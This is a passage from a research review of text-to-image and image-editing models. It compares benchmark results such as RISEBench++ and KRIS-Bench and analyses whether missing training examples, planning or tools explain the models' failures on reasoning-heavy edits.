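| Show-o2 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 52% |

FLUX.2-dev already leads OmniGen2 and Show-o2 when the prompt states the outcome, and they keep as large a share of their scores as it does when the prompt leaves the outcome out. FLUX.2-dev is better at drawing altered scenes, but these figures don't show that it is better at working out what the scenes should look like. It also doesn't lead every unified model, since Bagel with written reasoning scores about as high.

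Both comparisons use finished models that differ in size, training data and text encoder as well as in how their parts connect. Any of these differences could produce the gaps. Lei and colleagues urge caution about a related comparison between diffusion and unified models because they tested so few. A fair test would train two models of the same size on the same data with the same text encoder, and block the return flow in one of them.

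The experiments with invented material have the same limitation, but they don't show an advantage for two-way flow either. Without written reasoning, Bagel scored slightly lower than Qwen-Image on both the arithmetic and codes and the invented people. Blip3o scored highest on the invented people. It uses a set of extra vectors, called queries, to extract information from the language part. When Niu, Jin and colleagues decoded these queries for the question about Kaelorix's favourite fruit, the middle ones related to his traits, such as "kid" and "male", and the last ones to strawberries. They interpret this as a hidden form of step-by-step reasoning. Blip3o's advantage is small, though, and it did no better than Janus-Pro on the arithmetic and codes, where such reasoning should have helped.

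### Whether missing examples explain the weak link

A model can know what a scene should contain and be able to draw it, yet still fail because that knowledge doesn't reach the picture, which makes this a separate cause of failure. In UReason, removing text that Bagel had written itself raised its score from 17.8% to 62.6% with no further training. A shortage of training pictures can't explain the failures that this fixed.

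Missing training examples may still explain why the link is weak. An image network learns to use whatever information in the text helps it predict its training pictures. If captions nearly always state what is visible, the network gains little from learning to use conclusions that the text leaves out. It then lacks examples that pair an implicit prompt with the correct picture, even if it has seen many similar pictures.

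A small training experiment supports this. Niu, Jin and colleagues had Bagel solve arithmetic prompts with written reasoning, kept the pictures that Bagel judged correct, and trained it on 5,000 prompt-picture pairs with the reasoning removed. When Bagel then generated pictures without written reasoning, its score on the easiest arithmetic prompts rose from 7% to 29%. The training added no outside facts or objects, so the gain probably came from a better link between reasoning and image generation. Other training methods have a similar aim, including the one in *ReasonUni* (2026), which uses editing examples that require reasoning.

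But a lack of examples with reasoning steps, which GIR-Bench proposes as a cause, can't be the whole explanation. All eight models in UReason had already learned to write out their reasoning before drawing, and ThinkMorph and Bagel-Zebra-CoT had trained on public datasets made for this purpose. They still drew far fewer correct pictures with their full reasoning than with the refined prompt alone. Their training may have contained too few examples where something comes up in the reasoning and is then rejected, like the sour cream.

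## How the failures appear in image editing

An image editing model has to interpret the source image as well as the instruction, because the image can change what the instruction means. If the instruction is "Drop a green marble into the water," the marble should end up on the bottom of an ordinary pool but on top of the ice in a frozen one. A language model that rewrites the instruction without seeing the image therefore can't reliably describe the correct result.

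An image editor has to change everything that follows from the instruction and keep the rest, and these two demands can conflict. If someone asks it to pull the plug in a swimming pool, the water has to drain and the beach ball floating on it has to drop, though the instruction mentions neither. The tiles and deckchairs have to stay as they were. An editor that has learned to change only what the instruction mentions will get this wrong. A mistake in reading the input, inferring the consequences, making the changes or preserving the rest is enough to spoil the edit.

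### Four kinds of failed edit

With the marble instruction and a photograph of an ordinary pool, the visible failures would look like this:

| Failure | Edited photograph | Target state reached | Rest intact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | The same pool, without a marble | No | Yes |
| Literal change | A marble in the water, but floating | No | Yes |
| Right idea, wrong place | A sunken marble in the paddling pool next door | No | Mostly |
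| Damage to untouched parts | A marble on the bottom, and different tiles | Yes | No |

*When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) collects examples of the first kind, in which the small open model FLUX.2 Klein 4B made little of the requested change. The paper tries a remedy similar to prompt rewriting. At the tenth of 50 steps, the model switches from the instruction to a caption of the finished picture. *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, classes an unchanged target as a "localization failure", which suggests that another possible cause is the editor not finding the object.

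The clearest example of a literal change is in *KRIS-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which asked editing models to add a piece of solid sodium to water. The models drew the sodium under the water, where real sodium would react violently and give off a lot of heat. KRIS-Bench gives separate marks for following the instruction and for agreeing with real-world knowledge. An edit that adds a wooden block at the bottom of a water tank earns the first mark but not the second, because wood floats.

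The gap between the instruction-following and knowledge scores gives a rough idea of how common literal changes are. On natural science, GPT-4o scored 76.5 for following instructions and 67.8 for knowledge, while Bagel scored 38.3 and 28.0. An edit that fails the instruction also fails on knowledge, so the gap of about ten points for each model comes from edits that followed the wording but got the science wrong. Bagel lost far more points, about 62, by not carrying out the instruction properly.

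In one edit documented in *ImagenWorld* (2026), the model was told to replace the top-left crate with a yellow warning sign and to stand a pink and a yellow cartoon character in a doorway. It put the sign in the wrong position and drew a red and a green character. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem with editing text in images, where a new word may have to match the colour or font of the old one. In nine of 21 failures inspected for the paper, the model acknowledged such a constraint but couldn't locate the part of the picture it applied to.

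Editing models can also change parts of an image that should stay the same. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a light-switch puzzle in which the correct edit changes only certain cells of a grid. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 altered nearly the entire grid. In an extreme version of this failure, which ImagenWorld also documents, the model generates a whole new image instead of editing the original.

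### From RISEBench to RISEBench++

The main evidence on editing comes from two versions of one benchmark. *Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025) introduced the first, RISEBench, which has 360 edits that require temporal, causal, spatial or logical reasoning. GPT-4o's image model scored highest overall at 28.9%, but got only 10.6% on the logical cases. Most open models scored close to zero. By June 2026, *RS-Gen* (2026) listed GPT-Image-1.5 at 51.4% on this test, GPT-Image-2 at 49.4% and Nano Banana Pro at 48.3%.

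Yang, Zhang and colleagues released the larger RISEBench++ in October 2026. It has 1,000 cases, each in English and Chinese:

- 200 temporal cases, which ask how a scene looks earlier or later
- 200 causal cases, which ask what an action or event does to it (these are the closest to interaction prompts)
- 200 spatial cases, such as showing a building from another side
- 200 logical cases, such as mazes, sums and pattern puzzles
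- 100 counterfactual cases
- 100 "hybrid" cases, which chain three to five edits of different kinds

They tested 58 methods: 19 closed models, 34 open ones and five agent systems that combine several models or tools.

Model judges score each edit from 1 to 5 on three scales. Instruction reasoning measures whether the edit reaches the target state given in a reference text or picture. Appearance consistency measures whether everything that should have stayed the same did, and visual plausibility measures the quality and realism of the changed regions. An edit succeeds only if it scores 5 on every scale that applies, and logical cases are not scored on plausibility. The table gives the percentage of successful edits with English instructions.

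| Model | All | Counterfactual | Causal | Temporal | Spatial | Hybrid | Logical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 56.6 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 64.0 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 54.6 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 51.5 | 38.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 44.9 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct | 23.0 | 21.0 | 37.5 | 30.5 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
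| Bagel with written reasoning | 11.4 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Bagel | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Sunburst is one of two versions of GPT-Image-2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI recommends Sunburst where editing precision matters and the other version, Flare, for fast everyday work (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). Flare scored 46.0%. With 1,000 cases, chance alone can shift a score by a point or two, so Sunburst's lead over Nano Banana Pro could be due to chance, although it grows to four points with Chinese instructions.

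HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct, the best open model, scores below OpenAI's April 2025 model, GPT-Image-1 (31.8%). Written reasoning more than doubled Bagel's score, but very little of the gain came from the logical and hybrid cases.

Sunburst's hybrid score is not evidence that mixing kinds of reasoning is especially hard. It completed 39% of the hybrid chains, compared with 58.6% of the other 900 cases. If each step in a chain were as hard as one of those cases and independent of the other steps, Sunburst would complete only 20% of three-step chains and 7% of five-step chains. It may have done better than this because the individual steps are easier, or because a later edit sometimes hides an earlier mistake.

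Weaker editors also accumulate errors over a chain of edits. In one such chain, the editor must advance a clock by an hour, rotate the whole clock 180 degrees, and then turn the minute hand clockwise 3,600 degrees, which is ten full turns and returns the hand to where it started. The clocks drawn by Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 and HunyuanImage-3.0 progressively lost structure and sharpness over the chain.

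### Counterfactual edits are not the hardest

Closed models do nearly as well on counterfactual edits as on temporal and causal ones, even though few photographs show a world with altered laws. This suggests that missing examples are not the main obstacle. Across the 18 closed models that took the whole test, the average success rate is 56% on causal edits, 55% on temporal, 52% on counterfactual, 43% on spatial, 18% on hybrid and 15% on logical. Sunburst does best on counterfactual edits.

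The counterfactual category is somewhat easier than its name suggests. In 30 of its 100 cases, the model has to correct or create an anomaly, such as an anatomical error. Correcting one means restoring the ordinary picture, which the model's training already biases it towards. The judge also marks pictures down for breaking the laws of physics in the temporal, causal and spatial categories, but not in the counterfactual one.

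Sunburst scored 71.4% on the 70 cases that change a law or fact, so the anomalies don't explain its result. The lenient marking may explain part of it. On instruction reasoning alone, Sunburst averages 78.3 out of 100 on counterfactual edits, slightly less than on temporal (81.0), spatial (81.3) and causal ones (83.1). Counterfactual edits have the highest success rate because their marks for consistency and plausibility are nearly perfect, at 99.5 each. With Chinese instructions, causal edits succeed slightly more often than counterfactual ones (70.5% against 69.0%). So for the best current editor, counterfactual edits are about as hard as ordinary causal ones.

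Open models still have serious trouble with these edits. HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct succeeded on 40.0% of the anomalies, 12.9% of the cases with a changed law or fact, and 50.0% of the causal edits that need only common sense. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 shows the same pattern, scoring 40.0%, 7.1% and 38.8% on those three categories. This is consistent with the gap between open and closed models on CF-World's altered scenes.

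### Why puzzles come out worst

Sunburst solved 32.5% of the puzzles with a known rule, such as mazes and board games, and 18.2% of those where it had to work out the rule from the picture. No method scored above 31.2% on these. The hardest task was continuing a pattern of symbols, on which Nano Banana Pro did best with 25.6% and Sunburst got 12.8%. The typical mistakes were symbols in the wrong position or turned the wrong way.

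Image editors may fail on puzzles because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A Sudoku has one solution, whereas many different pictures of a rusty gate would be correct. An editor that fills each cell correctly 95% of the time would complete only about 36% of grids with 20 empty cells. Missing examples may also contribute, since ordinary editing datasets probably contain few solved mazes. Unfamiliar imagery is an unlikely cause, because grids and symbols are easy to draw.

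A general inability to reason also can't fully explain the failures, because editors' scores on the same type of puzzle vary widely. Nano Banana Pro solved 66.7% of the mathematical problems and Sunburst 29.6%. On a task that requires inferring a rule from one picture and applying it to a new one, Qwen-Image-3.0 got 55% right, Sunburst 15% and Nano Banana 2 none. That task has only 20 cases, but chance can't explain a spread this wide. Differences in training might explain it, though the paper has no evidence on this.

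Some of the difficulty comes from reading the source image. Sunburst's success rate on causal edits was 78.8% when common sense was enough, 66.3% when the edit needed specialist knowledge, and 55.0% when the right change depended on details in the picture, such as the current reading on a gauge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that some editors got the gauge's new value right but failed because they changed other parts of the display.

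### Which marks the editors lose

Average marks on the three scales, out of 100, show where the points go:

| Model | Instruction reasoning | Appearance consistency | Visual plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 68.1 | 96.3 | 98.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 69.8 | 87.7 | 96.8 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct | 38.2 | 75.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 36.0 | 64.0 | 90.7 |
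| Bagel with written reasoning | 33.3 | 61.2 | 75.0 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from making plausible pictures to working out what to change. The leading editors' scores support at least the claim that making plausible pictures is no longer the bottleneck. Sunburst's reasoning score on the logical cases is 27.0, the same as its success rate there, so damaging the rest of a puzzle barely lowered its success rate. Nano Banana Pro's overall reasoning score is slightly higher than Sunburst's, but it ranks second because it preserves less of the source image.

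The second half is less certain, because the reasoning score depends on both working out the correct edit and carrying it out. A symbol in the wrong cell could come from faulty reasoning or inaccurate drawing. The paper's RISE-Agent, which leaves the planning to a separate language model, is a more direct test.

High scores for consistency and plausibility also mean less when an editor changes little, because an untouched photograph is perfectly consistent with the original. On temporal edits, the open model Boogu-Image-0.1-Edit averaged 96.6 for consistency and 91.1 for plausibility, but only 31.5 for reasoning. These scores would fit an editor that often leaves the scene nearly unchanged.

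Four people marked 200 edits by Nano Banana Pro and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to check the model judges. For instruction reasoning, the judge's marks correlated with theirs at 0.84 and differed by 0.48 points on average. Correlations were lower for consistency (0.61) and plausibility (0.41). The plausibility correlation is low partly because the marks vary so little. People gave full marks for plausibility to at least 85% of the pictures in every category except the hybrid one. They gave full marks for reasoning to 65% of the causal edits, 46% of the counterfactual ones, 20% of the logical ones and none of the hybrid ones. The human marks therefore also show the contrast between plausible pictures and wrong answers.

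The agreement looks a little better than it is, for two reasons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues chose their judges by the judges' performance on these same pictures. Success also requires exactly 5 on each scale, so an average error of half a point can reverse quite a few verdicts.

### A test where preservation is the weaker point

*TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness using new photographs that had never been on the internet. Five people rated each edit on how well it followed the instruction, how well it preserved the rest of the image, and its visual quality. An edit succeeded if it averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 on all three.

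| Model | Instruction followed | Rest kept | Visual quality | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana Pro | 46.0% | 42.1% | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 46.9% | 39.2% | 36.6% | 20.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 45.6% | 35.3% | 34.4% | 19.7% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 41.4% | 38.4% | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 42.0% | 9.6% | 21.0% | 5.7% |

All five editors followed instructions more reliably than they preserved the rest of the picture or maintained its quality. The gap was largest for GPT Image 1.5, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute largely to over-editing. Yet the same model averages 80.5 out of 100 for consistency on RISEBench++ with Chinese instructions.

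An average mark and a pass rate aren't directly comparable, and many TECCI instructions, such as changing the text on a sign, leave less to infer. The marking standard probably matters too. Agrawal and colleagues built an automatic rater from Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that judges consistency in RISEBench++. After they rescaled its marks to match the human ones, the rater passed only 5.4% of GPT Image 1.5's edits on consistency. The model can evidently detect much of the damage, so RISEBench++ may use a more lenient standard.

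### Where KRIS-Bench and other rankings agree

KRIS-Bench, the source of the sodium example, has 1,267 edits and is independent of RISEBench. A model judge gives each edit up to four marks, for consistency, quality, following the instruction and real-world knowledge, and the score is their average. In 2025, GPT-4o came first with 80.1, while Bagel scored 53.4 with written reasoning and 47.8 without it. Late that year, *ReasonEdit* (2025) reported 56.2 for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report October 2026 results in which the two GPT-Image-2.5 models lead with 92.9 and 91.9.

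GPT-Image-2.5 leads on both KRIS-Bench and RISEBench++. On both benchmarks, the best closed models are well ahead of the open ones, and Bagel edits better with written reasoning. The results for logic seem to conflict. The top model scores 89.1 on logical reasoning in KRIS-Bench, while Sunburst solves 27.0% of the logical cases in RISEBench++. Much of that difference probably comes from averaging, because the KRIS-Bench score includes consistency and quality, and a model can do well on both without solving the problem. In 2025, GPT-4o's logical score of 71.6 combined 81 for consistency and 95 for quality with 59 for following the instruction and 51 for knowledge.

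In KRIS-Bench, Wu and colleagues report that five models, including both versions of Bagel, did slightly worse on directly visible facts, such as number and position, than on tasks that need scientific or social knowledge. This is only weak evidence against the missing-data argument, because four of the five can't take several input images and received zeros for the tasks that require them, all of which count as factual here. On the other factual tasks, plain Bagel scored 58.1 and 54.5, above its 52.2 for scientific and social knowledge. Only GPT-4o really did worse on visible facts, by less than two points.

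*MIEScore* (2026), which tests edits that combine several source images, ranks GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro as the strongest models overall. GPT-Image-2 is ahead there on interactions and physical understanding, but on causal edits in RISEBench++, Nano Banana Pro scores 71.0% and GPT-Image-2 scores 64.5%. Wan2.7-Image also does well in MIEScore. Its Pro version scored 0% on the 78 English RISEBench++ cases with several input images but 32.1% on the same cases in Chinese, so the English run probably failed for technical reasons.

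GPT-Image-1.5's rank varies the most across benchmarks. It has the highest score on the original RISEBench in *RS-Gen*, ranks tenth among the closed models on RISEBench++, and ranks last of the five models in TECCI, where people judged how much each model changed in the image without being asked.

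## Whether added reasoning data, planning and tools close the gap

Attempts to fix these failures also test whether missing training data causes them. If it does, adding reasoning-heavy examples should help much more on prompts like those examples than on others. Another possible cause is that models don't work out the outcome a prompt implies. In that case, a plan from another source should help without any change to the image model. Both explanations can be true, since added examples may also teach a model to infer.

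### Indirect instructions for ordinary edits

In *ReasonPix2Pix*, Jin, Ling and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to supply the missing examples. For 8,013 of their 40,212 training examples, they kept pairs of pictures from InstructPix2Pix and had GPT-3.5 write several indirect versions of the instruction, then choose the best. For the rest, they made new edited pictures. Software picked out the things named in a caption and located them in the picture. GPT-3.5 then chose one to replace and wrote an indirect instruction, and an image model drew the replacement. In one example, a butterfly on a flower becomes a bee.

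Most of these edits are ordinary replacements, so the model has to infer the edit from the wording, but the pictures are familiar. The dataset therefore tests only one part of the argument, that models lack examples linking indirect text to familiar pictures.

The test set has 1,000 pictures made in the same way. Each has an indirect instruction and a direct one, such as "Turn A to B". Both instructions have the same target picture. The table shows how similar the results were to that target, where 1 is a perfect match.

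| Editor | Direct instruction | Indirect instruction | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MagicBrush | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| InstructDiffusion | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| ReasonPix2Pix | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

ReasonPix2Pix beats MagicBrush by 0.01 on direct instructions and by 0.11 on indirect ones, so most of the benefit is on the kind of instruction that the new data added. But the test favours ReasonPix2Pix, because an indirect instruction often allows several reasonable edits, and a model trained on 28,000 examples from the same process as the test can learn which edit GPT-3.5's instructions usually refer to.

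The model also uses LLaVA, a vision-language model, to process its instructions. Jin and colleagues found that adding LLaVA without fine-tuning improved results only slightly, but in that version the image network had not been trained to use LLaVA's output. A better control would train the same model on the same pictures with direct instructions.

In *EditWorld*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) changed the pictures as well as the wording. Their dataset covers seven kinds of edit, including physical changes such as popping a balloon and story events such as Snow White eating the poisoned apple. For one part of the dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of the first picture, an instruction and a description of the result. An image model drew the first picture and then repainted the area that had to change.

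The description of the result includes the consequences, such as the puddle and the leftover coal and carrot for a melted snowman. InstructPix2Pix's caption for the zombie edit left such details to the image model. The other part of EditWorld comes from videos. The researchers chose two frames that show the same subject before and after a large change, and language models turned a description of the clip into an instruction.

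Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested their editor on 500 examples drawn at random from the same data, and it beat InstructPix2Pix and MagicBrush. This suggests that an editor can learn these seven kinds of edit, but the test can't show whether the training helps with other kinds. *Learning Action and Reasoning-Centric Image Editing from Videos and Simulations* (2024) also added examples of actions and their results, and concluded that such edits were still hard. It leaves open whether an editor can learn to make them in one step or has to generate the whole sequence of events as a video.

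### A hundred thousand examples of 18 kinds

*UniREditBench* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger training set of 100,421 examples, each with a source picture, an instruction, written reasoning and an edited picture. The examples fall into 18 kinds. Nine are real-world changes, such as damage from a collision or the effect of operating a device, and nine are games and puzzles, such as Sudoku and mazes.

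For the real-world kinds, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded a small set of handwritten descriptions, and GPT-4o drew both pictures. For the games, Python programs generated the pictures and the correct solutions. Gemini then scored the examples on six scales, and only those with full marks on all six stayed in the set.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned Bagel on both the reasoning and the pictures to make UniREdit-Bagel. Their benchmark has 150 cases of each of the same 18 kinds, and GPT-4.1 judges the edits. The table shows average scores out of 100.

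| Model | Real-world changes | Games and puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bagel with written reasoning | 57 | 45 |
| UniREdit-Bagel | 76 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 62 |

UniREdit-Bagel still trails GPT-4o on real-world changes, where GPT-4o drew its training pictures, but it is far ahead on games, where programs supplied the right answers. This fits the earlier point that a model can't easily correct an error that runs through all its examples. (GPT-4o also drew the benchmark's real-world reference pictures, which may help its score there.)

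### What carried over to other tests

Han and colleagues also tested the model on the original RISEBench, where an edit counts only if it gets full marks on every scale.

| RISEBench category | Bagel with written reasoning | UniREdit-Bagel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | 4.7% | 22.4% |
| Causal | 15.5% | 18.9% |
| Spatial | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| Logical | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| All | 9.2% | 18.3% |

On KRIS-Bench, the overall score rose from 60.8 to 65.5. Logical reasoning gained 12.6 points, and the other five categories gained between 2 and 4.

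These two benchmarks differ from the training data mainly in their pictures and wording, although the paper calls them "out-of-distribution". RISEBench tests changes over time, new viewpoints and puzzle solving, all of which are also in the training set. The large gain in logic on KRIS-Bench is what the missing-data argument predicts, since half of the categories added to the training data are games and puzzles.

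The small gain on causal edits is harder to explain. The five of the 18 kinds that involve objects acting on one another gained between 15 and 35 points on the researchers' own benchmark. Yet the causal category gained least on RISEBench, with only about three more correct edits out of 90. RISEBench doesn't count partial improvements, and chance matters with so few cases, but the skill may also depend on features of the training examples that RISEBench doesn't share.

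One of the experiments comes closer to testing transfer between kinds of reasoning. Without the games, the fine-tuned model scored 73.8 on real-world changes, and with them it scored 75.7. So about 17 of the 19 points that Bagel gained on real-world changes came from real-world examples. That supports the prediction that examples help most on their own kind. The extra two points are interesting because a Sudoku board contains no facts about collisions or melting. Perhaps the games gave the model practice in drawing what its written reasoning specified. (A model judge found that 84% of the finished model's pictures agreed with its reasoning, but there is no figure from before the training.)

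Both versions of the model trained on real-world examples, so this experiment doesn't show how well a model does on a kind of reasoning it never trained on. A stricter test would train a model on 17 of the 18 kinds and test it on the one left out, repeating this for each kind. Scores on the missing kind should rise above the original Bagel's if the training teaches a general skill, but stay close to them if the model needs examples of that particular kind. The examples are already sorted by kind, but Han and colleagues did not report this test.

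### Rewarding the reasoning and the picture together

Reward training scores a model's own attempts instead of showing it one right answer for each prompt, as fine-tuning does. *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied reward training to the unified model Janus-Pro. The model writes a plan for the picture and then generates the picture patch by patch, and the training updates both stages at once. The trained model improved on the original Janus-Pro by 13% on T2I-CompBench and by 19% on WISE.

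*ReasonUni*, from October 2026, is a later method of this kind for X-Omni, an open autoregressive model that uses one set of tokens for reading and drawing images. One round of training works like this:

1. The model receives a picture and an editing instruction, such as placing a seltzer tablet into a glass of water. It writes four different descriptions of the edited scene.
2. It draws four pictures from each description, 16 in total. At this stage it no longer has the source picture, so the description has to cover everything that should stay the same.
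3. Each picture gets a reward for its similarity to the correct edited picture. The program averages the codebook vectors of each picture's tokens and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. Each description gets the average reward of its four pictures.
5. An update makes the better descriptions more likely, along with the better pictures from each description.

Let $R_{k,j}$ be the reward for picture $j$ from description $k$, and let $S_k$ be the average reward for that description. The strength and direction of the two updates depend on

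$$A_k^{\text{text}} = \frac{S_k - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{sd}(S)}, \qquad A_{k,j}^{\text{image}} = \frac{R_{k,j} - S_k}{\text{sd}(R_k)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one description has the tablet fizzing and its two pictures score 0.8 and 0.6, while another leaves the tablet intact and its pictures score 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the model becomes more likely to write the first description. The picture that scored 0.5 also becomes more likely, because it scored higher than the other picture drawn from the same description. A simpler method that compared all four pictures directly would penalise the 0.5 picture for a mistake in the description.

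This separation seems to help. The method raised the average score on WISE and GenEval++ (a test of colours, counts and positions) from 42.5 to 47.4. With a separate description for each of the 16 pictures, the average was 45.4. When GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards instead of a comparison with a known target, the average was only 44.2, and training took 68 hours instead of 25.

### Where ReasonUni's gains came from

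*ReasonUni* reports gains over X-Omni of 13.00 points on WISE and 15.71 on GenEval++. Both figures come from the weaker of two starting versions, which had only had ordinary fine-tuning. The version that had already gone through reward training gained much less.

The paper also includes a version of the method without editing instructions, in which the model describes an unedited picture and redraws it from its own description.

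| Starting version | Test | Before | Redrawing only | With editing instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned | WISE | 24 | 34 | 37 |
| Fine-tuned | GenEval++ | 7.5 | 20.4 | 23.2 |
| Reward-trained | WISE | 45 | 45 | 48 |
| Reward-trained | GenEval++ | 40 | 43.2 | 46.8 |

For the fine-tuned version, redrawing alone accounts for 10 of the 13 points gained on WISE and about 13 of the 16 on GenEval++. A description of an unedited picture is an attribute-style caption, and training sets supposedly already contain many of those. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that reasoning examples were missing. Redrawing may have improved the model's drawing or its use of its own descriptions. Some of the WISE gain may also come from better-looking pictures, since realism and appearance make up as much as 30% of that score.

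The reward-trained version gives cleaner evidence that the reasoning data helps. Redrawing left its WISE score unchanged, and the editing instructions then raised it by three points. Scores in all six subject areas rose by 2 to 5 points over the starting version.

The test prompts don't closely resemble the training data. The training examples, drawn from RISEBench, KRIS-Bench, Han and colleagues' dataset and a new synthetic set, are all edits of an existing picture, while WISE and GenEval++ prompts have no source picture. Many of the synthetic instructions also require a different kind of inference, such as identifying "the vessel on the desk used for holding hot beverages" before changing its colour. So the three-point gain on WISE seems to reflect some transfer. GenEval++ is less relevant because prompts such as "A photo of three yellow trucks and three green couches" require no inference.

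In a control experiment, the examples alone made little difference. UAE, an earlier method that also has a model describe and redraw pictures, used the same training examples and number of steps. It raised the fine-tuned version's WISE score from 24 to 26 but slightly lowered its GenEval++ score.

*Towards Reason-Informed Video Editing in Unified Models with Self-Reflective Learning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in video editing. The researchers built 56,000 training examples, partly by having GPT-4o rewrite direct instructions so they no longer named the edit. Fine-tuning on these examples helped. They then added a second training signal, the probability that the model's own vision-language part would answer "Yes" when asked whether an edit had succeeded. This raised the overall score on one of their two test sets by 10% over fine-tuning alone. The model could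 evidently recognise some mistakes that the examples had not taught it to avoid. However, the test edits came from the same sources as the training data, so this experiment doesn't test new kinds of reasoning either.

### A planner for a small image editor

RISE-Agent, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced alongside RISEBench++, leaves the image model unchanged. It has three parts:

- The planner, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, studies the picture and the instruction and works out the target state. It can search the web and use seven solvers, including ones for arithmetic, shortest paths and Sudoku. It then writes either an explicit prompt or a short drawing program.
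- The executor carries out the plan. It sends prompts to FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a small open editor, and runs drawing programs with 12 exact operations, such as drawing a line or recolouring a region. These operations leave all other pixels untouched.
- The verifier, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, checks the result. It can accept it, ask for a local correction or send the task back to the planner. The system allows one new plan and two rounds of corrections, and keeps the best attempt.

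This planner takes the image as input, so it can detect whether the pool is frozen, unlike a language model that rewrites the instruction from the text alone. The next table shows the percentage of successful edits as Yang, Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time.

| Category | Editor alone | With planner | With planner and tools | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | 16.0 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 58.5 |
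| Causal | 16.5 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Spatial | 22.0 | 48.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Logical | 0.5 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| Counterfactual | 17.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 66.0 |
| Hybrid | 2.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| All | 12.9 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

The planner accounts for 27.6 of the 35.1 points gained, without retraining, drawing tools or second attempts. With it, the small editor does about as well as GPT-Image-1.5 (40.6%). The editor could therefore already draw the edits in at least two fifths of the cases. Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough estimate of how often the editor works out an edit it can draw, which is about a third overall. The true share is probably lower, because the planner also makes mistakes.

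The counterfactual results are the most surprising. On the 70 cases with a changed law or fact, the editor alone succeeds 15.7% of the time and the full system 70.0%, close to GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst's 71.4%. But in CF-World, open models lost more than half of their score even when the prompt stated the outcome. One possible reason is that CF-World's prompts also contain the invented law, while a planner can describe the outcome and leave the law out. Another is that an editor starts from a photograph and has to draw only the change. Neither explanation is certain, because the two benchmarks use different cases and scoring rules.

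### What the tools and the verifier add

The tools add only 2.1 points overall, but they more than double the success rate on logical cases. In a maze, for example, a solver can find the path and a program can draw it, so the image model may contribute nothing. Success on these cases is therefore weak evidence about image models, though it is a good sign for users. The tools make temporal and spatial edits worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that exact drawing operations suit natural photographs poorly and can leave visible artefacts.

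The verifier adds another 5.4 points, the least certain part of the gain. It gives the system extra attempts, which would help even with a mediocre checker. Gemini-3-Flash is both the verifier and the benchmark's judge of reasoning and consistency, so the system corrects or discards attempts that the judge would probably mark down. A mistake that Gemini-3-Flash tends to overlook can pass both checks. A different judge, or people, could score the same pictures to measure this effect. The human check of the benchmark's judges included none of RISE-Agent's edits. The planner's gain is unaffected because the planner-only version had no verifier.

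The full system also does worse with Chinese instructions, falling from 48.0% to 40.3% overall and from 39.0% to 25.0% on logical cases. Sunburst loses only about one point overall. Small differences between versions of the system, such as the 2.1 points from the tools, may therefore not hold in other conditions.

Other systems that plan before editing do much worse. On cases with a single source picture, RISE-Agent succeeds 48.3% of the time, Mind-Brush 21.8%, InterleaveThinker 20.6%, IntentEdit 13.2% and ImAgent 3.5%. Mind-Brush scores this low even though it also looks up outside knowledge. A planning step is therefore not enough, but these systems differ in several ways at once, so the scores don't show which part matters most.

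RISE-Agent's planner, GPT-5.1, may also help in several ways at once, by reading the source picture better than the editor does, knowing more facts and writing clearer prompts. But a planner may not always need to be this strong, since Bagel could write good enough prompts for itself in UReason.

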